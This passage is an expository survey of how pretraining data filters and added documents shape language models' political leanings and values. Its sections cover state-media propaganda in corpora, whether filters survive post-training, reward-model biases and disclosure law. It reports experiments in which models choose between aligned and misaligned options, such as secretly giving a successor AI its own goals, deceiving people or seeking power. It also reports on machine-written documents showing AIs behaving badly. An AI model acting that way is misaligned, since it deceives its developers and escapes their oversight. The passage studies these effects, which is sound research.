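Harm filters do not target political opinion. Stranisci and colleagues ran guardrails on sentences that none of their four filters had flagged. Of the sentences that Alibaba's guardrail judged unsafe, 22.8% fell under "politically sensitive" topics, which the filters don't cover. A harm filter could still remove opinions by removing text that contains words often used with them. In the open corpora, left-leaning documents more typically discuss LGBTQ rights, while right-leaning ones more typically discuss Christianity and gun laws. A list of sexual terms like C4's might therefore remove more left-leaning text, but this is a guess.

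### What partisan text does to a model

An early experiment showed that the mix of opinions in a corpus can affect a model. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) further trained two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six corpora: left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning sets of news articles and of Reddit posts. They first removed potentially hateful text so that any effect would come from ordinary writing. They then tested the models on the 62 statements of the political compass test, which gives social and economic scores from −10 to 10, with higher scores being more conservative or right-wing.

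Training on left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03. Most shifts were much smaller. The Reddit corpora moved its social score by 1.60 on average and the news corpora by 0.64. Training for longer on more partisan text did not push the scores to the extremes.

The team also trained the partisan versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech. Their overall accuracy barely differed, but they had different strengths. The table shows their scores on hate speech against five groups.

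| Further training | Black people | LGBTQ+ people | Christians | Men | White people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning news | 89.9 | 90.2 | 87.8 | 85.6 | 86.2 |
| Left-leaning Reddit | 89.8 | 90.0 | 87.7 | 86.2 | 85.1 |
| Right-leaning news | 88.8 | 88.9 | 89.6 | 86.9 | 86.4 |
| Right-leaning Reddit | 88.0 | 88.4 | 87.7 | 83.7 | 86.9 |

The left-leaning versions were one or two points better at recognising hatred of Black and LGBTQ+ people. Feng and colleagues conclude that right-leaning versions were better at recognising hatred of men and white people, but the evidence for men is mixed, because one right-leaning version scored highest and the other lowest.

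Evidence on newer models is broader but only correlational. Ceron and colleagues tested models on 239 statements from European voting-advice websites and compared the models' positions with those in their training data. Across seven model-dataset pairs, the correlation averaged 0.88. But the pretraining corpora are so similar that a model would probably match another model's corpus almost as well. The correlation therefore can't show that a model got its positions from its own corpus.

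### State media that filters let through

Research on Chinese propaganda comes closer to showing cause and effect. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) started with articles that the Communist Party's Publicity Department had scripted and others from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. They then searched for long stretches of the same wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus that its makers had already cleaned.

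About 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64% of the Chinese text and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a blocklist of such sites would miss most of the copies.

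To test the effect, the team trained Llama 2, a Meta model with 13 billion parameters, further on one of three sets of Chinese documents:

- news that the government had scripted
- other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates
- random web text that excluded documents from the first two sets

Each version then received ordinary post-training in English. All three became more favourable to the Chinese government when questioned in Chinese, but the scripted news had the largest effect. The model trained on 6,400 scripted articles gave a more favourable answer than the original model almost 80% of the time. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on random web text answered that it is, while the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy.

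The comparison with other state news suggests that the scripting matters as well as the subject. But text concentrated at the end of training may have more effect than the same text scattered through a whole corpus, and nobody outside the companies knows how much of it is in commercial models' training data. In a blind comparison of GPT-3.5's answers about China, research assistants judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to the government in 75.3% of cases. Across 37 countries, the team found that the less free a country's press was, the more the models' answers in that country's language tended to favour its government compared with their answers in English.

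Languages with little text online are especially exposed to state media. Li, Haider and colleagues found that state media supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb's multilingual counterpart, and over half of those pages came from controlled outlets. State media supplied only 0.2% of the Chinese pages, because Chinese has far more text of other kinds. Removing all state media would be a crude remedy, because it would also remove the 6.8% of Māori pages that come from independent public broadcasters.

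### Removing viewpoints on purpose

Some developers select by viewpoint and explain why. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for 34 European languages from the Latvian company Tilde. The developers first blocked websites under European Union sanctions, including Russian state outlets, a step they regard as a legal obligation. The remaining Russian documents still included pro-war and anti-Western text, so they sorted those documents into 200 clusters by vocabulary and removed the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT topics. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

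They argue that Russian law had already filtered the text. Publicly opposing the war in Ukraine can bring up to 15 years in prison, and other laws suppress favourable speech about LGBT people. The text that remains on the Russian web overrepresents the state's view, and a model trained on it would learn that view as the normal one.

However, the filter selects text by subject, not opinion. It could remove an exile's essay against the war along with the propaganda it answers, or a gay teenager's forum post along with anti-gay abuse. Bergmanis and colleagues acknowledge that they may have lost social and cultural nuance, particularly from forums. They have not tested the model for political bias, so it is unclear whether the filter achieved its purpose.

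In China, the government sets the limits on training data. Under a 2024 technical standard, TC260-003, developers are to assess each source before collecting from it and reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal or unhealthy". That category includes pornography and incitement to violence, but also content that undermines national unity or harms the country's honour. When a source is just over the limit, the rule excludes about 19 acceptable pages for every unacceptable one. An entire discussion site could be excluded because one post in 15 was unacceptable. A national standard that builds on TC260-003 took effect in November 2025.

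In June 2025 Elon Musk proposed rewriting training data as well as removing parts of it. He said xAI would use its model Grok to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding missing information and deleting errors, and would then retrain on the result. The company released Grok 4 in July and Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Grok writes, in October. Neither release shows how much rewritten text went into training. A filter can only select from what people wrote, whereas rewriting can replace their claims with new ones. If the rewriting model makes the same mistake on thousands of pages, the corpus will no longer contain the conflicting claims that might have exposed it.

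### Is open selection better than unnoticed selection?

When developers describe their filters, outsiders can find mistakes. Critics could object to Tilde's topic filter only because the company described it, whereas researchers had to rebuild GPT-3's filter before they could measure whom it disfavoured. When a developer also gives a reason for filtering, critics can ask whether it applies that reason consistently. Bergmanis and colleagues filtered only Russian by topic because, they argue, the other languages in their corpus come from places where people can express many views. Those languages include Turkish and Serbian, but Li, Haider and colleagues class nearly all the state media of Turkey and Serbia as controlled. Private outlets and emigrants may still supply enough variety of views.

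Deliberate selection, however, can do more damage than accidental selection. A quality filter that unintentionally disfavours a view usually leaves some text expressing it, while a filter that targets the view can remove nearly all of it. When a government orders the filtering, its rule also binds every developer in the country, so people there may have no differently trained model for comparison. Publishing the rule doesn't give its critics the power to change it.

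Publishing filtering criteria can also help propagandists evade them. Bergmanis and colleagues cite investigations of the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that published 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently more to get into training corpora than to reach human readers.

If two developers remove the same text, the one that discloses the removal has acted better, because others can check its reasons. But disclosure alone cannot justify a removal. A disclosed rule that removes criticism of the government is worse than an undisclosed preference for long pages, even though the preference is harder to detect.

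### Can a corpus be balanced?

Ceron and colleagues decline to recommend that developers seek neutrality by using equal amounts of left-leaning and right-leaning text, partly because giving every opinion equal room would include defenses of Nazism. Equal totals can also leave individual issues unbalanced. If the left-leaning half is mostly about housing and the right-leaning half mostly about taxes, the model will still be trained on mostly one side of each debate. The midpoint between left and right also depends on the country.

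Mixing opposed accounts doesn't necessarily bring a model closer to the truth when some of them contain false claims. Li, Haider and colleagues gave four models state-media articles to consult while answering questions about 251 disputed territories. Pooling articles from all the claimants made the answers more consistent across languages than using one side's articles, but it also produced the lowest agreement with Wikipedia, the study's measure of factual accuracy. The experiment did not involve training, and Wikipedia is a debatable authority on contested borders.

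Balance makes more sense as an aim for disagreements that would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts, such as how heavily to tax inheritance. For factual claims, the aim should be accuracy, including an accurate record of who believes what. A model needs some text about Holocaust denial to recognise and rebut it, but it does not need as much text by deniers as by historians.

Many disputes mix facts with value judgments. Russian outlets in the state-media collection report that "the Crimea peninsula rejoined Russia", while Ukrainian ones report that "Russia annexed Ukraine's Crimea peninsula". Both sentences describe the same change of control, but they imply opposite judgments about whether it was legitimate. A developer who keeps both still has to decide how often each should appear.

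## Whether corpus choices survive alignment training

How often a corpus repeats each side of a dispute matters to users only if the effect survives post-training. A sceptic could argue that post-training overwrites whatever the model learned from the corpus, in which case filters would determine very little about the finished assistant's values.

The objection has obvious support. A base model will often answer an insult with another insult, while the assistant built from it usually declines. But developers train against insults on purpose, and they don't train on most of the opinions and attitudes a model could pick up from its corpus, so those may survive alignment training.

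### How reward training changes a model's odds

Reinforcement learning favours high-scoring answers, but developers usually also penalise the model for moving far from its starting point. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the formula for the model that best balances the two:

π_tuned(y|x) = π_base(y|x) × exp(β × r(x, y)) / Z_x

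Here π_base(y|x) is the base model's probability of giving answer *y* to prompt *x*, r(x, y) is the reward for that answer, and β sets how much the reward counts against the penalty. Z_x makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is the same for every answer, so it cancels when we compare two answers, A and B:

tuned odds of A = base odds of A × exp(−β × (r_B − r_A))

Suppose a parent asks whether a baby should sleep in the parents' bed. The base model is nine times as likely to advise against it (A) as to approve (B), the reward for B is 1 higher than for A, and β is 1. After tuning, the odds of A over B are 9 ÷ 2.72, or about 3.3 to 1. Training has moved the model towards B, but it still gives A 77% of the time.

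Suppose a different filter had left the base odds at 3 to 1. The table shows how often each model gives answer A after the same reward training.

| β × reward advantage of B | Base odds 9 to 1 | Base odds 3 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 75% |
| 1 | 77% | 52% |
| 2.2 | 50% | 25% |
| 5 | 6% | 2% |

In every row, the first model's odds are three times the second's. Giving both models the same reward training never changes that ratio, but a strong enough reward makes both give B nearly every time, so users would hardly notice the difference. If both answers earn the same reward, as in the top row, training doesn't change the filter's effect.

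The formula describes an ideal result for each prompt separately. Real training adjusts parameters that all prompts share, so rewarding an answer on one subject can change answers on another. Training on example answers doesn't follow the formula at all. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much of a corpus's effect survives.

### Removing text about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of a filter in *Alignment Pretraining*. They asked whether models trained on text about badly behaved AI systems come to behave like them. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each, mostly from the DataComp-LM corpus. That corpus had already passed a quality filter, so "unfiltered" here means only that text about AI was left in.

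For the filtered model, a blocklist removed most discussion of AI and hostile portrayals of thinking machines, such as HAL 9000. The team replaced the flagged text, 9.3% of the pretraining data, with repeats of other documents. The team trained two more models on the unfiltered corpus plus machine-written documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems face high-stakes choices. The systems choose badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

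The team then gave the models 2,671 questions, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. In one question, an AI designing its successor can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it follow the AI's own goals. All four models received the same post-training, on 2.15 million example conversations and then 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned option. The last two columns differ in whether the prompt called the model "an AI assistant" or a "helpful, honest, and harmless" one.

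| Training text | Base model | Post-trained, "AI assistant" | Post-trained, "helpful, honest, and harmless" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 41% | 34% |
| AI-related text filtered out | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 12% | 9% |

In the base models, the filter lowered the misaligned share by 14 points. After post-training, the gap was 10 points when the prompt gave the plainer description of the model, 6 with the fuller description, and 4 with none. About 30% to 70% of the filter's effect therefore survived, depending on the prompt.

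Adding aligned examples had a larger and more durable effect. Post-training brought the unfiltered model down to 34%, while the model with aligned examples was at 9% both before and after. The added documents covered the same scenarios as the questions, which might explain much of the effect, so the team also tested the models on 1,503 questions based on a textbook for which they had written no documents. With the fuller description, the unfiltered model was at 31% on these questions after post-training, and the model with aligned examples was at 7%.

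This was a fairly mild test of post-training. The safety examples were mostly about toxic or dangerous requests, while the questions were about deception and seeking power, and the team used no reinforcement learning. Ordinary models of similar size did well without any specially written documents. With the fuller description, OLMo 2 chose the misaligned option 8% of the time and Olmo 3 chose it 13% of the time. Tice and colleagues had borrowed their post-training examples from Olmo 3, so something else must explain Olmo 3's better score, perhaps its corpus or its reinforcement learning.

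On a personality test, the base model trained with aligned examples scored lower on manipulativeness and psychopathy than the one trained on unfiltered data, but post-training removed most of the differences between models.

#### Bad examples, better model

The model trained on extra misaligned examples scored worst before post-training, at 51%, but improved to 21% afterward, much better than both the unfiltered and the filtered model. If post-training only weakened the effects of the corpus, this model should still have scored worst.

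Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour makes that behaviour easier for post-training to target, which is also the argument for leaving toxic text in a corpus. Timing seems to matter too. When they added misaligned examples only during midtraining, or only in a short run after it, the post-trained models chose the misaligned option 42% and 43% of the time. Those models had read about a tenth as many misaligned examples as the models exposed earlier.

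The explanation remains uncertain. The model trained on misaligned examples throughout became less misaligned early in midtraining, while its training data still included them, and the team could not explain why. They also trained each version only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

This result counts against the claim that corpus choices specify values, because specifying values requires predicting how a choice will affect them. A developer who added those documents would have changed the finished model, but probably in the opposite direction from the one they expected.

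### Reward models have leanings of their own

The formula treats the reward as separate from the base model. In practice, developers usually make a reward model by training an existing language model on people's choices between pairs of answers. Pretraining can therefore affect the finished assistant through both its starting probabilities and the reward scores that are supposed to correct them.

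Christian and colleagues studied ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score each model gave every token in its vocabulary. In an earlier study, some of the same researchers compared two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the one built on Llama to versions of "Freedom".

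To see whether this was a fluke, the team used 54 versions of the question and words that psychologists had sorted into two kinds. "Agency" words, such as "success" and "skills", concern individual goals, while "communion" words, such as "family" and "friends", concern relationships. Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing ever.

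The averages differed by about 0.4 standard deviations (Cohen's *d* of 0.40 to 0.43). If the rankings followed bell curves, a random draw from the higher group would be higher than one from the lower group about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. Describing the contrast as "freedom" against "love" makes it sound larger than it was. Even among the ten highest-scoring answers from Llama-based models, communion words outnumbered agency words by 3.7 to 2.3 on average. For Gemma-based models, the figures were 5 to 0.

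#### Tracing the difference back

The same pattern appeared in Llama and Gemma themselves, in both their post-trained and base versions. The team also compared the two families by running the formula backwards. Any model can be treated as a reward-tuned version of another, and the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities then shows which answers the imaginary reward favoured. Very rare tokens can produce huge ratios, so the team weighted each one by its average probability in the two models. If *p* is a token's probability in the first model and *q* its probability in the second, its score is

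½(p + q) × (log q − log p).

When a small post-trained Gemma was the first model and a small post-trained Llama was the second, "Freedom" scored highest among about 85,000 tokens, and "Love" scored lowest apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of differently sized models, and the gap tended to grow with model size.

#### How much preference data it takes

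Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, using identical data and settings. On a set of 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training, then stopped narrowing. Experiments with a second dataset suggested that mitigating the difference takes roughly 100,000 pairs or more.

That isn't always enough. Reward models built on Qwen, Alibaba's model family, still differed from both of the others after 100,000 pairs. Another team's Llama-based and Gemma-based models showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 pairs, though that team's method was designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text and may have preserved its leanings too.

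In the case of the parent's question, suppose that people's ratings favour B by 1, but the reward model has inherited a lean of 0.5 towards A. The net reward for B is then 0.5, and the tuned odds of A are 5.5 to 1, compared with 3.3 to 1 without the lean. The team did not train assistants with their reward models, so the size of this effect in a finished assistant is unknown.

The comparison shows that differences from pretraining can persist through training on a good deal of preference data, but it doesn't show that the corpus caused them. Llama and Gemma also differ in architecture, vocabulary and training methods, any of which could be the cause, and neither company has disclosed its corpus in full.

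### When ordinary training wears a value away

The sceptic's best evidence is an experiment on compassion for animals. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that Meta had already post-trained. They trained one copy on roughly 2,500 machine-written documents that link AI assistants with concern for animal welfare, and another on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. They then trained both copies on ordinary instruction examples unrelated to animals. The table shows how another language model scored the copies' answers to 26 questions about animal welfare.

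| Ordinary examples afterwards | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The document-trained model's score fell by 29 points after the first 2,500 ordinary examples, and after 5,000 its remaining lead was no longer statistically significant. In this case, post-training weakened a value it didn't target, since none of those examples argued against kindness to animals.

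Both copies had learned from text favourable to animals, so their equal final scores show only that documents had lost their advantage over questions and answers, not that compassion had vanished. Both scores also rose between 2,500 and 5,000 examples, which the researchers suspect is related to the format of the data. In a separate test, models trained on the animal documents showed more compassion for people, whom the documents never mentioned, and that difference survived later training.

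Brazilek and Tidmarsh acknowledge that their findings conflict with those of Tice and colleagues, and suggest that the order of training may explain it. They added documents after post-training, while Tice and colleagues added theirs before it. Quantity may also matter, since the animal documents contained about 5 million tokens and the aligned examples in the main experiment by Tice and colleagues contained about 5.5 billion. Late timing alone seems unlikely to explain the conflict, because the effect of aligned examples also lasted when Tice and colleagues added them only at the very end of base training. That model chose the misaligned option 9% of the time after post-training, though it had still been trained on about 100 times as much relevant text as the animal model. A pretraining filter is closer to the experiments of Tice and colleagues in timing and scale, since it acts before post-training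 and on the whole corpus.

### Values that show only after post-training

Post-training can also enlarge a difference. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) trained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. For one model, they inserted short first-person comments into about a tenth of the documents. Another language model wrote these comments, which judge the preceding text by a constitution of 35 articles on matters such as honesty, autonomy and harm. The comments made up only 0.55% of the tokens. All the models then received the same post-training on 300,000 conversations, with answers in the same reflective style.

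In one test, the models had to pick which of four actions fits the constitution. Another presented dilemmas in which an AI could choose something risky, such as deceiving people. The team had not trained the models specifically for these dilemmas.

| | Without comments | With comments |
|---|---|---|
| Following the constitution, base model | 49.3% | 52.1% |
| Following the constitution, after post-training | 55.2% | 66.7% |

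On the dilemmas, the model with comments made risky choices less often by 2.8 percentage points before post-training, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, and by 18.2 points after it. The team worded the prompts differently for base and post-trained models, so the gaps between models can be compared before and after post-training, but the scores themselves can't.

The benefit depended on how well pretraining and post-training matched. When Minder and colleagues replaced the reflective answers with the original answers to the same prompts, the extra benefit on the dilemmas did not appear. In another experiment, they removed every post-training conversation that cited certain articles of the constitution. The model without comments never cited those articles, but the model with comments still did at 21% of its usual rate on average, so it must have learned about them in pretraining.

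A developer who looks for a filter's effects only in the base model could therefore miss some of them. Tests on small models could miss effects too. In a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, the comments reduced risky choices by only 2.2 points after post-training. Penedo and colleagues used models of about that size to choose FineWeb's filters.

#### An ordinary harm filter, followed to the end

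Minder and colleagues also trained a model without harmful text and gave it the same post-training, so theirs is one of the few studies to examine the effects of a conventional harm filter on a finished model. A classifier rated every document from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful), and the filter excluded those scoring 3 or more, which contained about 5.5% of the tokens.

Filtering made little difference to the model's values. At the smaller size, the filtered model followed the constitution on 30% of questions and the unfiltered one on 26%, when guessing would give 25%. At the larger size, the team used the dilemmas to rank 16 values by how strongly each model favoured them. Learning and creativity ranked highest for both models, and privacy and freedom ranked lowest.

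This counts against the idea that harm filters do much to set a model's values, but the filter was imprecise. When the team had Claude re-rate 975 documents with the highest harm score, it confirmed only 2.7% as severe and judged 61% harmless. Typical mistakes included safety data sheets and source code, and losing those would hardly change a model's values. Post-training also taught both models the same constitution, which would tend to make them more alike. The tests covered how an AI should act in a dilemma, so they would not have detected a change in how a model describes gay people or judges someone who writes in African American Language, which are the effects that audits of harm filters give most reason to expect.

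### Hidden or gone?

A leaning that has disappeared from a model's answers may still exist inside it. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, compared an 8-billion-parameter Llama model before and after post-training. The base model's internal activity contained a direction that corresponded to partisan politics, and the post-trained model still had it. Tam then separated this activity into components. Those that represented policies were occasionally active in the base model and inactive after post-training. Tam concludes that post-training made the model politically neutral by disconnecting its partisan structure from its output, without erasing it.

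A structure that no longer affects a model's output isn't one of the model's values. It could become one again if later training reconnected it to the output, and companies often train open models further for their own purposes. Tam's study covers one model and one subject, and the idea that such neutrality is fragile is still a hypothesis.

Broader surveys don't settle whether the effects of corpus choices survive alignment training. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and compared the results with answers from about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey. The more advanced models clustered in a narrower range than any human population. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to alignment practices, which would mean that post-training moves models with different corpora towards the same values. But models also learn from much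 of the same web text, which could also explain the cluster, and the survey can't distinguish between the two explanations. The paper also reports that conventional post-training fails to overwrite models' underlying preferences, which seems to conflict with the alignment explanation.

### From these experiments to ordinary filters

Post-training doesn't erase everything a model learns from its corpus. The filter that removed text about AI still had an effect afterwards, and so did the scripted Chinese news in the experiment by Waight and colleagues. But most of these experiments added text, often written with a particular test in mind, and adding text can have a much larger effect than removing it. In the base models of Tice and colleagues, adding aligned examples equal to 1% of the corpus cut misaligned choices by 36 points, while filtering out 9% of the data cut them by 14.

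Even that filter had an advantage over ordinary ones, because it removed the subject the questions were about. A quality filter slightly changes the mix of thousands of subjects, so its effect on any one value could be much smaller. But it may also remove far more text, as FineWeb-Edu's filter does. The existing experiments don't show which difference matters more.

Researchers could test this directly by taking two models that differ only in a quality filter, like those Penedo and colleagues trained, and giving both the same post-training, including reinforcement learning. They could then ask the models about contested questions, such as whether a baby should sleep in its parents' bed, and check how they judge people who write in different dialects. Tice and colleagues estimate that each of their models cost about $35,000 to train from scratch, including post-training. At that price, a pair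 would cost $70,000. Three pairs would cost $210,000 and give some idea of how much results vary by chance.

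## Documenting the values in a filter

Outside researchers can run that experiment only on filters they can copy, such as FineWeb's filters and C4's word list. Most developers publish far less about their filters, and the law doesn't require them to publish much more.

### What developers disclose

Stranisci and Hardmeier compared seven filters and also surveyed 55 technical reports on language models, most of which they found through six public leaderboards. They searched each report for words such as "filter", "toxic" and "bias", and sorted the methods for keeping out harmful text into eight types. Some developers used only trusted sources such as Wikipedia, others used word lists or classifiers, and a few cited only a company safety policy.

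The survey lists ten models whose reports mention no filtering method: GPT-4, the 2023 version of Claude, DeepSeek-V3, Grok-2, Mixtral, Nova, Jamba, Reka, Alpaca and Zephyr. Alpaca and Zephyr hardly belong on the list, because their developers trained existing models further and had no pretraining corpus to filter. The developers of the other eight may have used filters without reporting them.

Stranisci and Hardmeier also conclude that descriptions of filtering have become vaguer. C4 is available with and without its word-list filter, so anyone can see what the list removed. But in a 2024 report on its Gemma models, Google wrote only that it used "both heuristics and model-based classifiers to remove harmful or low-quality content". The survey supports its conclusion with examples but doesn't count how many reports are vague.

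Recent documents from the leading companies are similar. The section on training data in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one sentence on filtering, which mentions a "data processing pipeline" that, among other things, reduces personal information. In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic refers to "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification". That sentence doesn't specify what the classifiers look for, which could be spam, hate speech or chemistry.

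Elsewhere in its card, OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra's better alignment partly to "the composition of our pre-training data". At least one leading developer therefore treats the choice of pretraining text as a way to shape behaviour, which is evidence against the premise that developers don't see these choices as being about values. The change may have involved adding text rather than filtering it out.

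OpenAI gives more detail in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which European law requires. The summary describes the text as "curated and filtered for quality and safety" but doesn't define "quality" or "safety". Its most specific exclusions concern copyright. OpenAI's crawler respects websites' requests not to use their content for training, and the company consults a US government list of piracy markets when deciding which sites to exclude.

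AIAL, a research group in Dublin, has found 80 of these European summaries and is grading them from A+ to F. The table shows some results from AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*. Each grade covers a whole summary, so it is only an indirect guide to what the summary reveals about filters.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
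| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

### Why a list of sources is not enough

Researchers have proposed standard forms for describing datasets. Timnit Gebru and colleagues modelled their "datasheets for datasets" on the sheets that come with electronic components. A datasheet explains why the creators made a dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, and what it is suitable for. It also records whether they kept the raw data and released their cleaning software, both of which would help anyone studying a filter.

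Emily Bender and Batya Friedman designed "data statements" specifically for language data. A data statement gives the reasons for choosing the texts, the varieties of language in them, and the backgrounds of the speakers and of the annotators who labelled the data. The annotators' backgrounds matter a lot for a toxicity classifier, as the errors with African American Language (AAL) showed. But a developer can't describe the people who wrote billions of web pages, because few pages identify their authors.

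Both forms mainly describe the text in a dataset, but a filter affects a dataset by removing text. FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu have the same sources, so a list of sources couldn't show that FineWeb-Edu contains a far smaller share of AAL.

Stating the filter's purpose helps only a little more. Toxicity classifiers differ in which sentences they flag for removal, so two developers who both filter "for safety" may remove different text. To see what a developer actually valued, readers need to know the criterion, how strictly the developer applied it, and whose writing the filter removed.

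### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU to publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form of the summary. California passed a similar law, AB 2013, which is now *Civil Code section 3111*.

| | EU template | California's AB 2013 |
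|---|---|---|
| Selecting text | If a provider used only part of a large public dataset, its general approach to choosing that part | Whether the developer cleaned, processed or modified the data, and for what purpose |
| Removing harmful text | A general description of measures against content that is illegal under EU law | The same question |
| Reference texts, thresholds and losses by group | Not required | Not required |
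| In force | Since 2 August 2025 for new models; from 2 August 2027 for older ones | Since 1 January 2026, for systems released from 2022 onwards |
| Penalty | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None in the law itself |

The EU's question about illegal content leaves out most of the filters that affect values. The European Commission excludes "data selection practices, for example to increase the capability of the model", which include quality filters. Most swearing, sexual writing and medical discussion is legal, so the question also largely leaves out word lists like C4's.

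The question about large public datasets could cover both kinds of filter, but it requires only a "general approach". OpenAI answered that its training data includes text from Common Crawl, but didn't explain how it chose the text. It mentions quality and safety filtering elsewhere in the summary.

The European Commission left out more detail to keep confidential "the precise manner in which providers curate the data". This conflicts with another of its aims, to help companies that build on a model assess how diverse the training data is and guard against discrimination. Those companies can't do so if they know which archive the text came from but not which tenth of it the developer kept.

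Regulators can learn more than the public. Under Annex XI of the AI Act, the technical documentation that providers must give the EU's AI Office on request includes their cleaning and filtering methods. The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

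California's question is broader because it covers any processing of the data, including quality filtering. But the law requires only a "high-level summary", so a developer might try to satisfy it with a phrase such as "to improve quality and safety". Courts are now considering how much detail the state may demand.

Elon Musk's xAI sued to block the law. In January it told a federal court that the law would "eviscerate" trade secret protections (Bloomberg Law, *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing*, 2026). It also argues that the law is too vague and forces companies to speak, in violation of the First Amendment. In early March a judge refused to suspend enforcement against xAI while the case continues, objecting to the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026).

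An appeals court heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026, and one judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not ruled by 28 November, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), so the law remains in force. The appeal concerns only a temporary block on the law, and the ruling will not settle the constitutional questions.

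### Publishing the code and the removed text

Some open projects already disclose much more than either law requires. Because Common Crawl and the code for FineWeb's filters are public, anyone with enough computing power can rerun the filters and recover what they removed. The Allen Institute for AI tested Dolma's toxicity classifier on different dialects of English. Stranisci and Hardmeier call this a notable exception in their survey. Researchers held hackathons with language-technology communities to choose which websites to collect for the multilingual model BLOOM.

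RedPajama-v2 comes close to the earlier suggestion that corpus builders publish pages with scores and let each developer choose a threshold. It contains lightly filtered text, along with quality scores that others can use. The dataset still reflects its builders' judgments, because they decided which scores to calculate.

Access to removed text lets auditors check whether a filter caused a gap in the data. Without it, Dodge and colleagues could have seen that AAL was rare in C4, but not whether the word list was responsible.

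Publishing everything a harm filter removes would be difficult, because the text may include private information and material that is illegal to share. A random sample would be safer, but it might contain too little writing from small groups. Suppose a filter removes 10% of the documents in some dialect, and the dialect makes up 0.03% of the pool, which is the share of FineWeb that Deas and colleagues' detector labelled AAL. To measure the 10% to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, researchers would need

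1.96² × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.01² ≈ 3,460

documents in the dialect. A random sample would have to contain about 11.5 million documents to include that many. For text from Common Crawl, a developer could instead publish the address and score of each removed page, leaving out illegal material, and let researchers retrieve the pages they want to study.

### A one-page record for the C4 word list

A short record could list the facts that reveal a filter's value judgments. C4's word list is a useful test case because independent researchers have already measured many of its effects.

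| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Keep offensive language out of the corpus for Google's T5 model |
| Reference texts | None. The words come from a list that the image company Shutterstock used to screen search suggestions |
| Threshold | One listed word anywhere on a page removes the whole page |
| Total removed | 8% of documents and 21% of tokens |
| Implied error costs | Keeping a harmful page is at least 2.2 times as bad as losing a harmless one, if 31% of the removed pages were harmful |
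| Documents removed, by dialect | African American Language 42%; Hispanic-aligned English 32%; White-aligned English 6.2% |
| Mentions of people removed | Western women 4.2%; post-colonial women 3.0%; Western men 2.3%; post-colonial men 1.6% |
| Alternatives rejected | For Google to complete. In a later test, Perspective API at a threshold of 0.7 removed less text and reduced toxic output almost as much |
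| Who decided | The Google team that built C4. Google would need to add who approved the list and whom they consulted |

The entry on error costs takes some working out, because a word list gives no probability that a page is harmful. The share of removed pages that really were harmful can stand in for it. In the sample Dodge and colleagues sorted by subject, 31% of the removed documents were in largely sexual clusters. If those documents were harmful and the other 69% were not, removing the whole batch was worthwhile only if

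0.31 × C_keep > 0.69 × C_remove,

so keeping a harmful page had to be at least 2.2 times as bad as losing a harmless one.

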